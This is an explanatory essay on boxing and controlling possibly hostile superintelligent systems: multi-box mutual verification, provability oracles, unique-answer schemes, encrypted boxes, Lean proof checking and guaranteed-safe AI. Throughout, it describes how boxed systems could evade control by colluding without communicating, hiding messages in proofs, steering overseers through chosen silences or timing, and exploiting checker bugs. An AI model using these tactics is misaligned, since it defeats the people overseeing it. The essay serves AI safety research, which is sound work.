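If people can't judge whether a superintelligent system is aligned, perhaps other superintelligent systems can. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes keeping several very different systems in isolated "boxes", where they can't talk to people or directly to one another. Each system modifies itself, then submits a proof that it is aligned. The others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. Systems gain reputation for correct judgements, and a system with a high reputation leaves its box once several others with high reputations have approved its proof.

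Negozio lets the "consistent group", the largest group of systems that usually agree with one another, decide which judgements are correct. The idea comes from a story about students who claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Truthful students will agree, but liars who didn't prepare for the question probably won't.

Negozio backs this up with a theorem. Suppose there are ten systems, and each honest one makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two honest systems then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

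0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The theorem assumes that at least two systems are honest, and that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. If both assumptions hold, the chance of failing to identify the honest group after 500 judgements is less than one in ten million.

The assumption about dishonest systems rules out collusion, which is the main danger. Suppose only four of the ten systems are honest, and the other six approve every proof. The six always agree with one another, so they become the consistent group, and the honest systems lose reputation for disagreeing with them. The six don't need to communicate to do this. Negozio assumes that every system wants to leave its box, which gives them all a reason to approve one another's proofs.

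A dishonest system could also judge 499 proofs honestly and lie about one. It would agree with the honest systems about 82% of the time and belong to their group. One such lie might not change the outcome, but a majority of the group could be such systems and lie about the same proof.

Negozio argues that isolated systems couldn't all settle on the same false meaning of "aligned", because there are infinitely many false meanings and only one true one. But systems that learned from similar data might share a misunderstanding, and we can't tell a shared mistake from the truth by agreement alone. Negozio requires the systems to be very different, but leaves open how to achieve this.

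The systems could also hide messages in their proofs. Negozio would shut down any system caught doing this and give a large reward to the one that reports it. A system could still receive a message and not report it because it values cooperating more than the reward, but Negozio treats an unreported message as one that nobody received.

Multi-prover interactive proofs also keep the provers apart, but they are much safer against collusion. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares the provers to crime suspects whom the verifier can check against each other. The protocol is sound even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they can't communicate once the questioning begins. This works because the verifier has a formal claim and knows which answers would be acceptable, whereas Negozio's protocol relies only on the systems' agreement.

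The alignment proofs in this proposal are in ordinary language, because Negozio prefers the ordinary meaning of "aligned" to a formal definition that might contain loopholes. The systems in the boxes therefore decide both whether a proof is valid and what it has to prove. If the proofs were formal, a short proof checker could replace the judges, and it wouldn't matter whether they colluded.

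## Using only certified outputs

The managers could also stop trying to find out their system's goal. They would keep the system isolated, ask only for outputs that a short program can check, and delete any that fail. They wouldn't need to know the goal, because an output that meets its specification is correct no matter what produced it.

But an output can pass the check and still do harm. There are many ways to write a valid hundred-page proof, and the system could choose one that carries a message to its reader. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) warned that even a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might contain an encoded threat meant to win the system more influence. The managers therefore also have to limit how much of the output the system chooses.

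### One bit about a theorem chosen in advance

If the system can write ordinary English, it may persuade an engineer to connect it to the internet. The managers could limit each answer to a single bit, for example by asking which of two policies is more likely to prevent an AI disaster. One bit is too little to persuade anyone, but nobody can check whether the answer is right, and a hostile system would name the worse policy.

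A stricter design allows only questions whose answers a program can check:

1. People write down a theorem in the formal language of ZFC.
2. The system sends a proof to a checker.
3. The checker prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. The managers destroy the proof unread, along with the hardware.

AI safety researchers call this a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, where "oracle" means an AI system that answers questions. If the checker works, the system can't make it print 1 for an unprovable statement. The system can only supply a proof or fail to, and it is hard to see how it could take over the world that way.

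It is also hard to see how anyone could save the world with certified outputs alone. A mathematician would learn that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, but not what the proof is. AI safety researchers might gain even less, because much of their work is figuring out which theorem to prove. A system that could suggest theorems would help them more, but it might propose a design for a "safe" AI with a true theorem about the design and a flaw that the theorem doesn't cover.

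In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. His standard for usefulness is high because he wants an AI system that can do something big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A box that falls far short of this standard could still be useful to mathematicians and engineers.

### Leaving only one possible answer

The managers can get a complete answer from the box by asking several yes-or-no questions. Suppose they want to seat Carol, David, Emma and Frank at two tables. Carol can't sit with David, and Emma can't sit with Frank. A plan is a row of four digits, one for each guest in that order, with 0 for the first table and 1 for the second. The four plans that work are 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. A system that can choose which one to hand over can use that choice to send one of four messages.

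The managers can remove the choice by asking for the valid plan that comes first in numerical order:

1. Does any valid plan begin with 0? Yes.
2. Does any begin with 00? No, because Carol and David would share a table. So the plan begins with 01.
3. Does any begin with 010? Yes.
4. Is 0100 valid? No, because Emma and Frank would share a table. So the plan is 0101.

For each yes, the system shows the checker a valid plan, and the checker tests it and throws it away. If the managers don't know how long the answer is, they can first search for the length of the shortest answer, which takes about 20 questions for answers of up to a million digits. They then need one question per digit.

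The scheme's weak point is its "no" answers, which may have no short certificate for a large problem because a claim like "No valid plan begins with 00" is about every plan. If the managers treat silence as a no, the system can again choose which plan they get. Staying silent on the first question makes them conclude that the plan begins with 1, and by choosing when to stay silent, the system can lead them to any of the four plans.

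An interactive proof solves this problem because a prover can also use it to establish a "no". The managers can then require a proof of every answer, and they can have a program ask all the questions and print only the final plan. The system can then only let the program print 0101 or make it print nothing.

The drawback is that the system has to prove that no earlier or shorter answer exists, which may take far more work than finding an answer. Christiano's version avoided this by relying on incentives. He imagined using a new AI system for each question, with each system caring most about its own survival. The managers would release a system that found a solution and destroy one that didn't, so no system would want to stay silent.

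Christiano also found a way to ask fewer questions. After finding the right length, the managers add random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions. If there are 1,024 solutions, ten conditions leave about one. The last system can then send its whole answer, since only one answer will pass. He estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion symbols long.

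Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Commenters had pointed out that the systems might coordinate without communicating. Each could stay silent unless the only proof left would help some future AI escape, in the hope that this AI would reward them all. Christiano had argued that a system wouldn't do this if it cared only about, say, whether someone pressed a reward button before a punishment button. But relying on this would require the managers to know what the system values, as with rational proofs.

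### Silence and timing

Even with interactive proofs, the system can refuse to answer. Suppose the managers ask about twenty theorems, all of which it could prove. By choosing which ones to prove, it can produce any of 2^20 (about a million) patterns of answers. One of those patterns might persuade the managers to drop a safe design and build a dangerous one, and the system could choose it without getting a false claim past the checker.

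The managers could write down all their questions in advance, along with what they will do after each possible set of answers. This works only if every set leads to a safe outcome, which is hard to ensure for a project that depends on new discoveries. They could also put the same questions to several different systems and stop using any system that fails to prove a theorem another has proved. That wouldn't help if all the systems had a reason to withhold the same proofs.

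Timing is easier to deal with. If the system can reply at any second within an hour, its choice of second carries almost 12 bits, because 3,600 is a little less than 2^12. The checker can remove this channel by always printing its result after exactly one hour.

### Running the system under encryption

A computer also gives off heat and radio signals, and a very capable system might find a way to use them. In an earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano suggested running the whole system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work with data it can't read.

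A toy version of homomorphic encryption works for addition. Someone who wants to add 5 and 7 in secret disguises them by adding 1,000 to each. A helper adds 1,005 and 1,007 and returns 2,012. Subtracting 2,000 gives 12, and the helper never saw the original numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption is much more secure and works for any program.

In Christiano's scheme, the system's code and everything it computes stay encrypted, so its activity has no effect on the outside world that anyone could detect without breaking the encryption. After the run, the managers destroy the system and decrypt a single bit that indicates whether the output passed the check. They decrypt the output only if it passed.

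The known methods were very slow in 2010. Like succinct arguments, they are secure only if the system can't solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. Christiano also noted that the computer holding the secret key might leak it through the same kinds of signals.

He hoped to use the box to obtain an AI system with a proof that it was friendly to people. One commenter doubted this, because the proof methods then under discussion were meant to preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers, and proving that a hostile designer's finished system was friendly would require much stronger methods. Another replied that the hostile system could find the proof itself, but people lacked a formal language for describing friendliness. This is the same specification gap as before, and encryption does not narrow it.

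### What people checked in the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

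A day later, volunteers had confirmed that the proof was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they established four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
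3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Several proof checkers accept the proof. They worked from an exported copy that couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, which covered all 175,187 files and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

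None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. Its second version has 265 pages and still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove. So for a while, mathematicians were in roughly the position of someone with a provability oracle, sure that the theorem was true but unable to follow the argument. But they could study the code, which the managers would have destroyed.

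A readable proof isn't necessarily easier to trust. Torres mentions a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, that appeared at about the same time. Readers using AI models had reported problems in it within hours.

The Riemann proof is good evidence that certified outputs can be valuable, but it doesn't test the box, because Claude was not confined to one bit and Alpöge guided its work for months. The proof also illustrates how difficult it would be to require a unique answer. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Nobody knows how to show that a proof this long is the shortest possible.

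According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of OpenAI's October mathematics papers and a construction that two others used. None of the three came with Lean code, so a rule of accepting only checked proofs would have kept them out. But the rule would also have excluded more than half of the release, because only about 45% of the papers had any Lean code.

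### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, contains a small example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and it rules out any solution of

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

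Lean would never accept a proof of this version, so nobody could use it to certify a falsehood. But managers with a one-bit box would see a 0 and might decide that their system couldn't prove Fermat's theorem. It would be more dangerous to accidentally add a condition that no numbers satisfy, because the theorem would then be trivially true and the checker would print 1.

Even a correct theorem may not be the one a reader has in mind. Of 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

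Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

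This is reasonable evidence if the prover is honest, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence if the prover is hostile and wrote the definitions, since it could choose them to make a misleading theorem provable. The managers would have to write the definitions themselves or read every one.

They also couldn't rely on any explanation that came with a proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and finds that the two don't correspond. A valid Lean proof establishes its formal theorem whether or not the written argument matches it. But an engineer who reads the written argument to learn why the theorem is true is relying on an argument that no checker has verified.

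### Mistakes in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. A slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report identifying the problem.

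A system that could find such bugs could get a false theorem certified. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is reassuring about current agents, but the managers want a method that works for a system with unknown goals.

Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error the main one missed. He compares using one to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. De Moura still recommends a second checker, provided that people keep both up to date, since the false disproof needed two separate bugs. But a second checker protects less if the prover looks for a proof that fools both, as the false disproof did.

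The developers responded by proving that a checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote, together with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. Breitner supervised the work closely, and Lean's original kernel checked the proof. Con-leche later helped to verify the Riemann proof. It is itself a useful certified output, although people didn't rely on the proof alone.

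The proof covers con-leche's design but not the software that turns it into a running program. The developers therefore wrote a second version in another programming language and proved that it follows the same method, so that the two are unlikely to share the remaining bugs. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) points out that any checker also depends on an operating system and a chip. In 1994, for example, a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor caused errors in some divisions.

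People can't eliminate this dependence, but they can make the part they have to trust much smaller than the proofs it checks. One checker for Metamath, a simpler proof system than Lean, is about 350 lines long, short enough for one person to read in full. It checks some 40,000 theorems in a few seconds.

### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend this approach from mathematics to actions. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order could start only if it receives a proof that the order meets the safety rules. An untrusted AI system could write the proofs, and a small checker inside the machine could verify them.

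In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others described a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

The weakness is in the property being proved. It is easy to state and prove that a DNA order contains no sequence on the list of known pathogens, but a new pathogen won't be on the list, so the order could still be deadly even if the proof is valid. Proving that the order will harm nobody would cover new pathogens, but it would require a model of human biology, and of what people will do with the DNA, that nobody has.

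Supporters don't need a perfect model for every use. They can start by translating rules people already follow, such as those for biological laboratories, into a form a machine can check. They can also allow for uncertainty by requiring safety under many different assumptions, though this makes proofs harder to find and may rule out useful actions.

Progress in 2026 has strengthened one part of the proposal much more than the other two. AI systems can now write enormous formal proofs, and the programs that check them have improved. Neither advance helps much with deciding what to prove. Experts can misstate even a theorem about whole numbers, and they are likely to have more trouble defining harm.

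Yudkowsky goes further in item 30 of MIRI's essay, arguing that any plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI will depend on facts that people don't know, so they couldn't work out what it would do even if they could read all of it. A plan they could fully understand would have to come from a system much weaker than people are in that field. He concludes that people can't make a decisive output safe to use by checking it.

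The Riemann proof is a counterexample to the broader claim that people can check only what they understand, because people became certain of the theorem before any of them could follow the argument. But they knew exactly what the theorem meant, whereas the meaning of "this plan will protect the world" depends on how the world responds. So item 30 is much more convincing for plans than for formal problems.

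A formal problem might still have a decisive answer. For example, physicists might one day specify exactly what a molecular machine has to do, and a boxed system could then search for a design, but nobody knows whether such a specification is possible. Christiano also warned that a design could be dangerous even if the system had no choice about which one to provide. If almost every cure for cancer that met the formal conditions also killed the patient, the first one on the list probably would too.

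The managers want software, not a way to save the world, and they can write a good specification for some of it. They could ask the system for a password manager with a proof that it never sends a password to an unapproved address, check the proof, and run the program without giving the system access to their servers. They couldn't get a reorganisation plan for the company this way, because they have no formal specification of a good one.
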